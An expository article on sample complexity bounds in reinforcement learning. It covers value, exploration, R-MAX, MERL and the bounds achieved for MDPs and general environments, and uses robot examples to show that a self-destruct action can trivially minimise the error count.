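# Sample complexity bounds and the performance of reinforcement learning agents

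## Agents, environments and the value of a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which learn to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and must work out which actions earn reward using only its record of past observations and rewards. One of the best-known guarantees proved about such agents is the sample complexity bound, an upper limit, valid with high probability, on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than it could. An agent that meets a low bound may collect a lot of reward or almost none, depending on how "than it could" is defined and on the kind of environment the agent is in.

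Consider a repair robot in a building with two rooms, an office and a workshop. At each step it can work in its current room or move to the other. Working in the office earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and moving earns 0. The building is one of two types, rich or poor, and working in the workshop earns 1 per step in a rich building and 0.2 in a poor one. The robot starts in the office, and its program contains all of these facts except the building's type.

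### The interaction loop

At each step t, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Then step t+1 begins. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on agents in very general environments, gives the example of a physical robot. The robot's actions are motor commands and data packets sent over a network, and its observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. The reward can come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. This restriction loses little generality, because multiplying bounded rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the best way of acting.

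The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history, possibly with some randomness. A learning agent is therefore a policy too. For example, "Work in the workshop once, then settle in whichever room gives more reward" is a single fixed rule, even though the robot that follows it behaves differently in the two buildings. Kakade's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), which gave the first sample complexity bounds for the standard setting, uses "policy" only for rules without memory and calls a learner an "algorithm". The wider usage lets us speak of the value of a learner, including the effect of its mistakes.

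An environment is also a rule that determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, let these probabilities depend on the entire past in any way. For example, an environment could give a robot a reward of 1 in the workshop only if the robot had already spent ten steps in the office.

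The agent does not know which environment it faces, so a guarantee has to cover a set of possible environments, called the environment class. For the robot, the class has two members, the rich building and the poor one. The theory assumes that the true environment is in the class, which Leike regards as a weak assumption when the class is large enough, for example when it contains every environment that a computer could simulate. The theory also assumes, more questionably, that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike notes that this is accurate for a program playing chess or a video game but often false for a machine in the real world, which is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and can be damaged by them.

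### Markov decision processes

Most of the literature works with a much narrower kind of environment. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the next observation and reward depend only on the last observation and the latest action:

P(next observation and reward | whole history, action) = P(next observation and reward | last observation, action)

The observation is then called the state, because it contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Both of the robot's buildings are MDPs whose state is the room the robot is in. The workshop with the ten-step rule is not an MDP if the robot observes only which room it is in.

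MDPs are tractable because states can recur. A robot that returns to the same room can keep a tally of what happens there and average out the noise. In a general environment no history ever occurs twice, since each step makes it longer, so Lattimore and colleagues could not use such tallies. Their algorithm instead compares the reward it collects over a period with the reward that each candidate environment predicts, and it discards the candidates whose predictions are too far off.

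In an MDP, the environment has the Markov property, but the learner need not. A robot that returns to the office may act differently than it did the first time because it has been to the workshop in between. So the best performance still achievable depends only on the current state, while a particular learner's future performance depends on its whole history.

### Value and horizon

To compare policies we need a single number for a whole future of rewards. The usual choice is a discounted sum. Fix a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and let h be the history before step t. The value of policy π from h is

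V(π, h) = E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + … ]

where E stands for the expectation when π picks all actions from step t on and the true environment supplies the rewards. Take γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

and since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 100. A robot that works in the office forever has a value of 50. (Leike multiplies all values by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.01 on that scale is a gap of 1 on this one.)

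The same quantity, 1/(1−γ), is called the effective horizon because it is roughly how far ahead the sum reaches. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. If we read γ as the probability that the process goes on for another step, the process stops with probability 0.01 at each step and lasts 100 steps on average. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. The first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight, and it takes 459 steps to cover 99 per cent. Proofs that need a firm cutoff multiply the horizon by a logarithmic factor. Lattimore and colleagues let their algorithm plan over (1/(1−γ)) · log(8/((1−γ)ε)) steps, which makes the neglected tail worth at most ε/8. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 668 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99999 the effective horizon is 100,000 steps, and Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*,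 point out that simulating so far ahead at every decision is infeasible in practice.

The optimal value is the highest value that any policy can still reach from a given history:

V*(h) = max over all policies π of V(π, h)

In an MDP we can compute it state by state, because the best continuation consists of the best next action followed by the best continuation from wherever that action leads. In the rich building the workshop has an optimal value of 100. From the office the robot can go there at the price of one unpaid step, so

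V*(office) = max( 0.5 + 0.99 · V*(office), 0 + 0.99 · 100 ) = 99.

In the poor building, the office has the higher optimal value, 50. A robot in the workshop does best to walk back to the office, which gives it a value of 0.99 · 50 = 49.5.

The maximum in the definition is over all policies, including those that happen to suit the building from the start. V* is therefore a demanding standard, equal to the value an agent could achieve if it already knew the true environment. It is less demanding in another respect, because it takes the history as given and counts only what the agent can still get.

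### Why a learner must explore

The robot can follow many policies. These are the values of three of them from the first step, with the optimal value for comparison.

| Policy | Rich building | Poor building |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the office forever | 50 | 50 |
| Go to the workshop and work there forever | 99 | 19.8 |
| Work in the workshop for one step, then settle in the better room | 99 | 48.71 |
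| Optimal value | 99 | 50 |

No policy can match the bottom row in both columns. In the rich building the optimal first action is to go through the door, and in the poor building it is to stay. The history is empty before the first step, so any policy has to treat the two buildings alike. Choosing at random does not help, because the policy would then sometimes take the wrong action in each building. Leike concludes more generally that no policy is optimal in every environment of a class, and Kakade similarly notes that in MDPs an algorithm without prior knowledge cannot be near-optimal at all times. An agent that has to learn from one unbroken chain of experience cannot avoid what Kakade calls its "youthful mistakes". A useful guarantee therefore has to allow either some number of non-optimal steps (sample complexity) or some amount of lost reward (regret).

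How much an agent fails depends on how much reward it must give up to learn about its environment. The robot gives up little. Testing the workshop loses it 1.29 in discounted reward if the building turns out to be poor, while never testing it loses 49 if the building is rich. The robot must choose between exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain, and exploitation, which means collecting the reward it already knows how to get. If it weighs its whole discounted future, it should test the workshop as soon as it gives the rich building a probability above 2.6 per cent. If it plans only three steps ahead, it will test only when that probability is above 69 per cent. If it plans two steps ahead, it stays in the office even when it is certain that the building is rich, because two steps of office work bring 0.995, while a step through the door and a step of workshop work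 bring 0.99. Sunehag and Hutter describe the same effect in the video game PacMan, where an agent that maximises its score in the current game, with a thousand games still ahead, is likely to explore too little and get stuck with a severely sub-optimal policy.

In the Bayesian approach, the designer assigns a probability to each environment and the agent maximises its expected value. This determines exactly how much the agent should explore, but the resulting policy is only as good as the probabilities. If the designer gives the rich building a probability of 1 per cent, the robot never leaves the office, so it never learns about the workshop and, in a rich building, earns 50 where it could have earned 99. Sunehag and Hutter object on these grounds that such a policy is optimal by definition with respect to the designer's assumptions and may do much worse in the true environment. This is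 why guarantees that hold for every environment in a class, without weighting them, are appealing.

All this assumes that the robot can walk back. A trap is a low-reward part of the environment that the agent cannot leave. The standard example, also used in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), is a robot that has been destroyed. If there is an open shaft behind the office door, a single exploratory step leaves the robot with a reward of 0 forever. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sums up the difficulty.

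### Judging from here or from the start

The question "How good is this agent?" can now be read in two ways. Suppose the building is poor and the robot tests the workshop. At the first step its value is 48.71 and the optimal value is 50, a shortfall of 1.29. At the second step it is in the workshop and about to try the work there. Its value is now 49.21 and the optimal value is 49.5, a shortfall of 0.29. At the third step it has seen the low wage and turns back. Its value and the optimal value are both 49.5, and the shortfall is zero from then on.

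That result holds if we compare the agent at each step with the best that is still possible from its current state. If we compare it with the best policy followed from the beginning, the trip to the workshop still counts, because the robot has a value of 48.71 from the first step, another policy had 50, and acting well later doesn't change that. Kakade states explicitly that the bounds in the 2003 thesis use the first, forward-looking comparison. They show that the agent behaves near-optimally from the states it happens to visit, but not that these are good states to be in. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* similarly observes that comparing an agent with a reference policy along the agent's own sequence of states leaves out whether the reference policy would have reached better ones.

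In the poor building, the two readings differ by little more than the reward lost on a short walk. Behind the door with the open shaft, they differ by all the reward the robot could have earned, because after it falls, both its value and the optimal value are 0. Whether we can learn anything about an agent's reward from a bound on its mistakes depends on this difference.

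## Sample complexity as a count of non-optimal steps

Sample complexity is the number of errors an agent makes over an infinitely long run. An error is a step at which the agent's value from that step onward is below the optimal value by more than a tolerance ε.

### The definition

Fix an environment, a policy π and a tolerance ε. Let hₜ be the history before step t that π itself has produced in that environment. The error count is

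L = the number of steps t at which V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) > ε

L can be infinite, and it is usually random, because chance in the environment shapes the history. Lattimore and colleagues therefore define the sample complexity of π, for accuracy ε and confidence 1−δ, as the smallest Λ such that

P(L > Λ) < δ for every environment in the class.

A single number Λ has to serve for all the environments, including the one that suits the agent least.

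With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a robot that tests the workshop for one step and then settles in the better room makes no errors in the rich building. In the poor building, it falls short by 1.29 at the first step, 0.29 at the second, and zero after that. Only the first shortfall exceeds ε, so the robot makes one error and its sample complexity is 1. Nothing here is random, so δ does not affect the result. A robot that always works in the office makes no errors in the poor building, but it falls short by 49 at every step in the rich one, so its L is infinite there and no Λ exists.

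L is a count of errors and does not reflect their size or timing. Shortfalls of 1.01 and 99 each add 1. An agent with Λ = 1,000 may make its errors at the start or scatter them over millions of steps, and it may be unable to tell when it has made the last one. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) state explicitly in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that they limit neither when an algorithm acts poorly nor how poorly it acts at those times.

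The most important part of the definition is that hₜ is the agent's own history. A bad decision therefore adds to L only at steps where the agent has not yet made it.

### Values, single actions and plans

The agent's value at step t depends on everything it will do from then on, including exploration much later. We could instead look only at the action it takes now, and count the steps at which V*(hₜ) − Q*(hₜ, aₜ) exceeds ε, where Q*(h, a) is the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally ever after.

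The two counts can be very far apart. In the rich building, a robot that stays in the office gives up only

V* − Q* = 99 − (0.5 + 0.99 · 99) = 0.49

with each single action, because it could still set out for the workshop one step later. With ε = 1, it never takes a bad action by this standard, though it puts off the walk forever and has a value 49 below the optimum.

The value count can also include steps at which the robot acts optimally. Suppose the building is poor and the robot works in the office for 100 steps before it tests the workshop. The office work is optimal, but the coming test lowers the robot's value by 1.29 · 0.99ᵏ when it is k steps away. This loss is more than 1 for every k from 0 to 25, so the robot makes 26 errors, 25 of them during optimal office work. Lattimore and colleagues use the value count, and remark that their main proof would be much shorter if they cared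 only about single actions.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Ji, 2020) and *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) use a third convention, which evaluates the agent's current plan as if the agent would follow it forever. In the poor building, a robot's plan to go to the workshop and stay there is worth 19.8, which is 30.2 below the optimum. But the robot will turn back after one low wage, so its actual value is only 1.29 below the optimum. The definition above, like Kakade's and that of Strehl and colleagues, accounts for such changes of plan.

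Ma and Lee also bound the sum of the shortfalls, which they call regret, and point out that a low sum does not imply a low count, or the reverse. With ε = 1, a thousand shortfalls of 0.9 add 900 to the sum and nothing to the count. Conversely, the sum may grow ever more slowly while errors keep occurring occasionally forever. Like the count, this sum follows the agent's own history, so it differs from the kind of regret that compares the agent with the best policy from the first step.

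### Samples needed to output a policy

In much of the literature "sample complexity" means something else, namely the number of samples an algorithm needs before it can output a good policy. The usual setting is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action one cares to ask about. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, analyse the most direct method: draw the same number of samples for every combination of state and action, estimate the transition probabilities, and solve the resulting MDP. With S states and A actions, the method needs on the order of

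SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log(SA/δ)

samples to find a policy that is within ε of the optimum from every state. Zurek and Chen also prove that no method that fixes its queries in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound with the same dependence on S, A, ε and γ. In a variant by Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, the agent lives through separate episodes. The sample complexity is then the expected number of episodes before the algorithm either names a policy that earns a required amount or declares that none exists.

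What happens during sampling does not matter in these settings. A simulated robot can step into the open shaft a thousand times, and the next query can start from the office again. Zhang and colleagues point out that exploratory actions with a simulator can be arbitrary, whereas the error count requires the agent to act on the policy it has learned so far. Under the error count, the agent also has no simulator and no separate learning phase.

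The two quantities are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. The best lower bound on the error count in discounted MDPs is also SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), up to logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen use the error count's full name, "sample complexity of exploration", and call it a "related but different setting".

### From E³ to PAC-MDP

That name comes from Kakade, who developed the measure from an earlier algorithm, E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. With discounted rewards, E³ is guaranteed to reach a state from which it knows a near-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps, and it stops there. With undiscounted rewards, it keeps running, and its average reward is guaranteed to approach that of the best policy among those that settle quickly into a steady pattern of behaviour.

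Kakade thought the distinction somewhat artificial and the stopping unnecessary. The thesis lets the algorithm keep running, treats it as a policy, and evaluates whether it is near-optimal from each state it visits. Steps at which it is near-optimal count as exploitation, and all others count as exploration. Kakade notes that the criterion is somewhat self-referential, since the algorithm generates the path along which it is evaluated.

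The main theorem concerns a version of R-MAX, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. It gives an upper bound on the number of exploration steps, and this bound does not depend on how long the algorithm runs. The bound grows as S²A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. This is also the number of probabilities needed to write down an MDP. Kakade's lower bound grows only as SA, which suggested that an agent can act well without an accurate model of its environment. For deterministic MDPs the upper and lower bounds coincide.

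Strehl and colleagues put this line of work into a common framework by calling an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, its error count is below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning from examples. The analogy is loose because a learner in Valiant's theory makes all its mistakes during training and then outputs a fixed answer. Strehl and colleagues consider Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model a closer match, since it counts the wrong predictions of a learner that keeps predicting indefinitely.

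### How R-MAX keeps its errors few

R-MAX counts how many times the agent has tried each available action in each state. The robot has four such state-action pairs, since it can work or move in each of two rooms. A pair is "known" once the agent has tried it m times. For known pairs, the agent estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities from its m samples. For unknown pairs, it assumes the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ). It then computes the best policy for the MDP built from these estimates and assumptions, and follows that policy until another pair becomes known. With γ = 0.99, the robot treats work in the workshop as worth 100 until it has worked there m times. This approach is called optimism, because the agent acts as if the most favourable environment it still considers possible were the true one.

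Strehl and colleagues begin their proof by choosing m. If m is of order S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability the estimates for all known pairs are accurate enough for the agent's model to predict the value of any policy that stays within known pairs to within ε. The agent never underestimates the values of unknown pairs, so the value it computes for its current state is at least V* − ε.

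Now consider the next H steps, where

H = 1/(1−γ) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))

is the effective horizon with a logarithmic margin. During these steps the agent fares as its model predicts, unless it runs into an unknown pair. Let p be the probability that it does. Such an encounter can cost it at most 2/(1−γ) compared with the prediction. Adding up the approximations gives

V(π, hₜ) ≥ V*(hₜ) − 3ε − 2p/(1−γ)

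If p is below ε(1−γ)/2, the last term is below ε and the agent is within 4ε of the optimum. So an agent more than 4ε below the optimum has a probability of at least ε(1−γ)/2 of reaching an unknown pair within H steps. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is at least a 1 in 200 chance within 461 steps.

These encounters, which the literature calls escapes, are limited in number. Each one adds 1 to the tally of an unknown pair, and after m visits the pair is known for good. There can be at most SA·m escapes in the agent's whole run. An agent cannot go on having a 1 in 200 chance of something that can happen only so many times, so the number of steps at which it has that chance is, with high probability, at most about SA·m times H divided by ε(1−γ)/2. Without constants and logarithms this is

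SA · S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) · 1/(1−γ) · 1/(ε(1−γ)) = S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶)

This argument doesn't require that the agent can return to earlier states. If the agent has moved to a region from which it cannot reach any unknown pair, then p = 0 and it is near-optimal from there, however much reward it gave up by going there.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) applies this argument to tasks in which the reward depends on the past, such as when the workshop gives a reward only after ten steps in the office. A small automaton can track the relevant history. Here it needs 12 states, one for each count of office steps from 0 to 10 and one for being in the workshop after that. Running R-MAX on all combinations of room, automaton state and action would mean learning 48 pairs. But walking through the door has the same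 effect whatever the automaton's state, so the paper's algorithm, QR-Max, learns the four room-action pairs once and the automaton separately. If the agent needs 39 samples for each uncertain pair and only one for each deterministic move of the automaton, the number of possible escapes drops from 1,872 to 180. The rest of the proof still applies, so QR-Max is PAC-MDP with a correspondingly smaller bound.

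In a simulated office on a 12-by-9 grid, QR-Max needed 24,222 steps on average before its returns were statistically indistinguishable from those of an optimal policy, and R-MAX needed 272,080. Trapasso and colleagues found the threshold of 39 by experiment rather than deriving it from their theorem. The runs therefore support the idea of learning the two parts separately but don't test the bound.

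### The best bounds for discounted MDPs

Since 2009, researchers have brought the upper bounds much closer to the lower one. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column gives the size of each expression for 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. With these settings, the tolerance ε is 1 per cent of the highest possible value.

| Algorithm | Order of the error bound | Source | Example |
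|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | Strehl and colleagues | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | Strehl and colleagues | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| MoRmax | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 10¹³ |
| UCB-Multistage | SA/(ε²(1−γ)^5.5) | Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 10¹² |
| UCRL-γ | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 10⁸ |
| EUBRL | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1−γ)²) | Ma and Lee | 4.4 × 10⁷ |
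| Lower bound for any algorithm | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | Zhang and colleagues | 4 × 10⁷ |

EUBRL maintains a probability distribution over possible MDPs and plans with a blend of a state-action pair's estimated reward and the agent's uncertainty about that pair. Uncertainty dominates at first, so the agent explores pairs it has rarely tried. As it tries a pair more often, its uncertainty shrinks and the estimated reward counts for more. Many optimistic algorithms instead add an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, which Ma and Lee consider misleading while that estimate is unreliable.

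When ε is at most 1/(S(1−γ)), the first term of EUBRL's bound is larger and the bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In the example, this covers every ε up to 10. For larger ε, the second term is larger, by a factor of up to S. Ma and Lee describe their result as the first of its kind for an agent without a simulator. However, a second algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, UCB-Multistage-Advantage, had reached SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) in 2020 for ε below an unspecified polynomial threshold. EUBRL's result adds an explicit range for ε. Both results use the convention that evaluates the agent's current plan.

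### MERL and arbitrary environments

All of these algorithms depend on states that recur, but Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), an algorithm by Lattimore and colleagues, does not. It takes as input ε, δ and a list of N environments, which may be of any kind as long as the true one is among them.

MERL keeps a list of the models that are still plausible, at first all N. Whenever it has to decide what to do, it considers the policies that are optimal for some model on the list and finds the one whose value differs most between two plausible models. Value here counts rewards over the next d steps, where d is the effective horizon times the logarithmic factor given earlier. If the difference is greater than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for d steps, which make up an exploration phase. Otherwise each candidate policy has roughly the same value under all plausible models, so it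 is safe to act on any of them, and MERL takes one step of the policy that is optimal for the first model left on the list.

After an exploration phase, MERL compares the discounted reward it has collected with the two predictions. It adds the prediction minus the reward to the high model's score, and the reward minus the prediction to the low model's score, each multiplied by 1−γ. If the true environment is one of the two, its score does not tend to rise, because its predictions are right on average. While the true environment is still plausible, its prediction lies between the high and low predictions, so at least one of the two models is off by more than ε/8, and that model's score tends to rise. MERL discards a model when its score exceeds a threshold that grows roughly with the square root of the number of phases in which the model took part. It keeps separate scores for small and large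 disagreements, and tests them only at spaced intervals so that a true model has fewer chances to be discarded through bad luck. The spaced testing is a variant of a technique in the algorithm UCRL2.

For the robot, with γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, a phase lasts about 668 steps. The two models differ most on the value of moving to the workshop and working there, which is worth 99 in the rich building and 19.8 in the poor one, so MERL sends the robot to the workshop. If the building is poor, each phase adds about 0.8 to the rich model's score, which passes the threshold at a test after the 49th phase. By then the robot has taken about 33,000 steps, earning 0.2 per step when it could have earned 0.5, and nearly all of those steps are errors. A human would have ruled out the rich building after the first wage, but MERL tests models only by the total reward of whole phases. If the building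 is rich, the robot goes through the same 49 phases without error, because the policy it tests is optimal.

The proof has to bound two kinds of steps. The first are those in exploration phases. Here the difficulty is that the agent cannot know which of the two models caused the disagreement, so it cannot tell which score ought to rise. A more involved argument shows that the number of phases is nevertheless limited. The second are steps at which the agent exploits but is likely to start exploring soon, like the robot whose coming test already lowers its value. They resemble the steps in the R-MAX proof at which an escape is likely. If exploration is likely within d steps, it will often happen, and it can happen only so many times. Putting the two together, Theorem 1 gives a sample complexity of

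N/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1−γ)))

up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The bound grows almost in proportion to the number of environments, however complicated each of them is.

### How large the bound is

The full statement of Theorem 1 includes the constants. Take N = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Values then lie between 0 and 10, and the tolerance is a tenth of that range. The leading term is N/(ε²(1−γ)³) = 10/0.001 = 10,000. The theorem itself gives:

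| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a phase, d | 10 · ln 80 | 44 steps |
| Bound on exploration phases | 2¹⁶ · N/(ε²(1−γ)²) · 612 | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bound on phases with exploration likely soon | 5.3 times as many | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Bound on errors | d times the sum of the two | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

The 612 is the squared logarithm, and the 5.3 is the factor for the separate scores. The result is a billion times the leading term. An agent taking a thousand steps per second could err at every step for 350 years without violating the bound.

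Such figures are a poor guide to how MERL would perform, because the proof uses loose bounds at every step. For the robot in the two buildings, the same formula allows 5.6 × 10¹⁵ errors, but the robot makes about 33,000. The theorem is informative about how the number of errors grows with N, ε and γ. The same caution applies to the expressions for MDPs in the earlier table, which also omit constants.

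Lattimore and colleagues show that the growth is nearly the best possible. They consider N environments, each with N actions. In the state where the choice matters, each action leads randomly to a period of high or low reward. In the k-th environment, action k's probability of leading to high reward is greater by ε(1−γ), and all other actions are alike. Finding the best action is like finding one slightly biased coin among N coins when the rest are fair. Detecting the bias takes on the order of 1/(ε(1−γ))² trials per coin. Each trial takes about 1/(1−γ) steps, because a period has to last that long to be worth up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the trials per action by the steps per trial and the N actions gives N/(ε²(1−γ)³). Lattimore and colleagues use a known theorem on such choices to turn this reasoning into a lower bound for every algorithm, with a further factor of log(1/δ). MERL's bound exceeds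 it only by logarithmic factors and constants.

This holds for the worst class of N environments, and MERL can do badly on classes with more structure. If we cover all MDPs with S states by a list of representative ones, N grows exponentially with S, and so does MERL's bound, although R-MAX's bound grows only as S². The gap arises because what the agent learns about one state of an MDP rules out a large part of the list at once. Computation is a separate obstacle, since finding the optimal policies takes time exponential in the horizon even if each model is quick to evaluate.

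### Infinite classes

A finite list is a strong restriction. If the workshop can pay any wage between 0.2 and 1, there are infinitely many possible buildings, but many of them are nearly the same. Lattimore and colleagues measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. For the workshop this is 100 times the difference in wages, since the robot could work there forever. A group of all the buildings within a distance of 1 from a central one therefore includes wages up to 0.01 above or below the central wage, and 40 such groups cover the whole range. A modified MERL keeps scores for groups instead of single environments. Its error bound is the same as before with N = 40, but applies to shortfalls greater than 2ε.

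This works for any class that is compact under this distance, because compactness implies that finitely many groups suffice however small we make them. Without compactness, there may be no finite bound. Suppose the workshop pays nothing until some unknown step k and 1 per step from then on, and that in one further building it never pays. Take ε = 1 and an agent with a deterministic policy, as in the paper's definition. Each trip to check the workshop takes three unpaid steps and lowers the agent's value by about 1.49, so it produces an error if the workshop is still not paying. If the agent would keep checking forever in the building that never pays, it makes infinitely many errors there. If it would stop at some point, there is a building in which the workshop starts to pay just after the last check, and there the agent stays in the office and makes an error at every later step.

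The class of all environments has the same problem, and so does the class of all environments that a computer could simulate. For any policy, the class of all environments contains one in which the policy acts sub-optimally infinitely often. This limits how much we can enlarge a class to make sure it contains the true environment, because the classes most likely to contain it are too large for a finite error bound.

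Even in a class with a finite bound, a low error count may be the wrong goal. Lattimore and colleagues concede that in some unrealistic classes the algorithm with the fewest errors heads straight into a trap, and they attribute this to a flaw in the criterion.

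## The self-destruct example

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this flaw with an agent that has the opportunity to destroy itself. If it takes the opportunity, it acts optimally ever after, because a destroyed agent could not do any better. They conclude that it can be a serious mistake to choose an agent for its low error count alone. Their example takes up one sentence and contains no numbers. The reasoning behind it has five steps:

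1. An error is a step at which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimal value from the same history.
2. Once the agent has destroyed itself, it receives a reward of 0 at every step, whatever it does. Every policy then has a value of 0.
3. The optimal value is the highest value of any policy, so it is 0 as well.
4. After the destruction, the agent's value therefore equals the optimal value at every step, and none of these steps is an error.
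5. An agent that destroys itself at the first step makes at most one error and earns no reward.

The first step is the definition of an error, and the result depends on it. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates Kakade's definition as requiring a bound to hold in any MDP with the given numbers of states and actions, and from any starting state. The bound therefore covers MDPs in which one of the states is "destroyed", including runs that begin in that state, where no agent can make an error.

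The second step requires only that the agent's actions no longer affect its rewards, not that the reward be exactly 0. A robot that locks itself into a room where it receives 0.3 per step regardless of what it does also makes no further errors. It can still make errors if its actions in the room affect its rewards. Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 10, and the robot can earn either 0.1 or 0.3 per step in the locked room. Earning 0.1 forever puts it 20 below the optimal value, so each of those steps is an error.

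### Three robots

Suppose a robot can work on several tasks. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the others give nothing, but the robot doesn't know which one is rewarded. It also has a switch that destroys it. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value is 100 as long as the robot is intact, since it could start on the rewarded task at once. Let ε be 10, a tenth of that.

If the robot presses the switch at the first step, its value at that step is 0 and the optimal value is 100, so the step counts as an error. From the second step on, both values are 0, so the robot makes one error in total.

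A second robot works on the wrong tasks for 500 steps and then on the paid one forever. When it has k unpaid steps ahead of it, its value is 100 · 0.99ᵏ, and it falls short by

100 · (1 − 0.99ᵏ)

This exceeds 10 when k is at least 11, so the robot makes an error at each of its first 490 steps. During the last 10 unpaid steps, the paid work is close enough to bring the robot within ε of the optimum.

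A third robot happens to work on the paid task from the beginning and presses the switch at step 10,000. Its value falls before then, because value counts future rewards and the robot will earn none after pressing the switch. When it is k steps away from pressing, its value is 100 · 0.99ᵏ below the optimal value. This gap exceeds 10 for every k from 0 to 229, so the robot makes 230 errors, 229 of them while doing the paid task.

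| Robot | Errors | Reward in 10,000 steps | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the switch at step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earns nothing for 500 steps, then 1 per step | 490 | 9,500 | 0.66 |
| Earns 1 per step, presses the switch at step 10,000 | 230 | 9,999 | almost 100 |

The robot that earns nothing makes by far the fewest errors, and the robot that makes the most errors is the only one still earning after step 10,000.

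As the last column shows, the slow learner earns a discounted reward of only 0.66 from the first step, hardly more than the robot that destroys itself immediately. The two would be almost equally good if we cared only about the first few hundred steps, but sample complexity is meant for agents that run for much longer. Kakade treats the discount factor as a planning horizon imposed on such an agent, and asks at how many points in its run the agent does well over the horizon ahead of it. For this kind of agent, total reward over 10,000 steps is a natural measure.

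Other ways of adding up the shortfalls have the same problem if they also follow the agent's own history. If we add the sizes of the shortfalls instead of counting those above ε, the total is 100 for the robot that presses the switch at once, about 10,000 for the robot that presses it at step 10,000, and about 40,000 for the slow learner. If we count single actions whose shortfall (V* − Q*) exceeds ε, the result depends on ε. Each wrong task loses the slow learner only 1, because it could still switch to the paid task one step later. With ε = 10, it therefore makes no errors, and each of the other two robots makes one. With any ε below 1, the slow learner makes 500 errors, and the other two still make one each.

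### A switch in every environment

Lattimore and colleagues raise the problem when they ask whether MERL, or a variant of it, could match the best possible error count in easy classes as well as in the hardest ones. They do not construct a class in which walking into a trap minimises errors, but a simple extension of the self-destruct example, given below, produces one.

The example starts with any environment class and adds one action, the switch, to every environment in it. Pressing the switch gives a reward of 0 at that step and every later step, and the agent knows this. Since rewards are never negative, pressing the switch is never better than the alternatives, so the optimal value stays the same after every history in which the switch has not been pressed. A learner that ignores the switch makes the same errors as before, so learning to earn reward is as hard as before.

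The policy that presses the switch at the first step makes at most one error in every environment of the class, whatever γ, ε and δ are. The best possible bound for the class is therefore at most 1. It can be 0 only if some policy is within ε of the optimal value from the first step in every environment of the class, which would leave an agent hardly anything to learn.

Adding a self-destruct switch can greatly lower the best sample complexity bound. For the N environments in the lower-bound proof by Lattimore and colleagues, every algorithm has a sample complexity of at least the order of N/(ε²(1−γ)³). With N = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this expression is 10 million. With the switch, the best bound is 1. The switch also gives a bound of 1 in classes where no learner had a finite bound. In the building where the workshop starts giving reward at an unknown step, a robot had to choose between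 checking forever and giving up too early. If it can destroy itself, it has a policy with a bound of 1. Even the class of all environments has such a policy if we give each environment the switch.

This does not contradict the theorem that no agent has a finite bound in the class of all environments. That class also contains environments in which the same action does nothing, or opens a door to other rooms. An agent that presses the switch in one of those survives and can keep making errors forever. The bound in the example is small only because the action destroys the agent in every environment it might be in.

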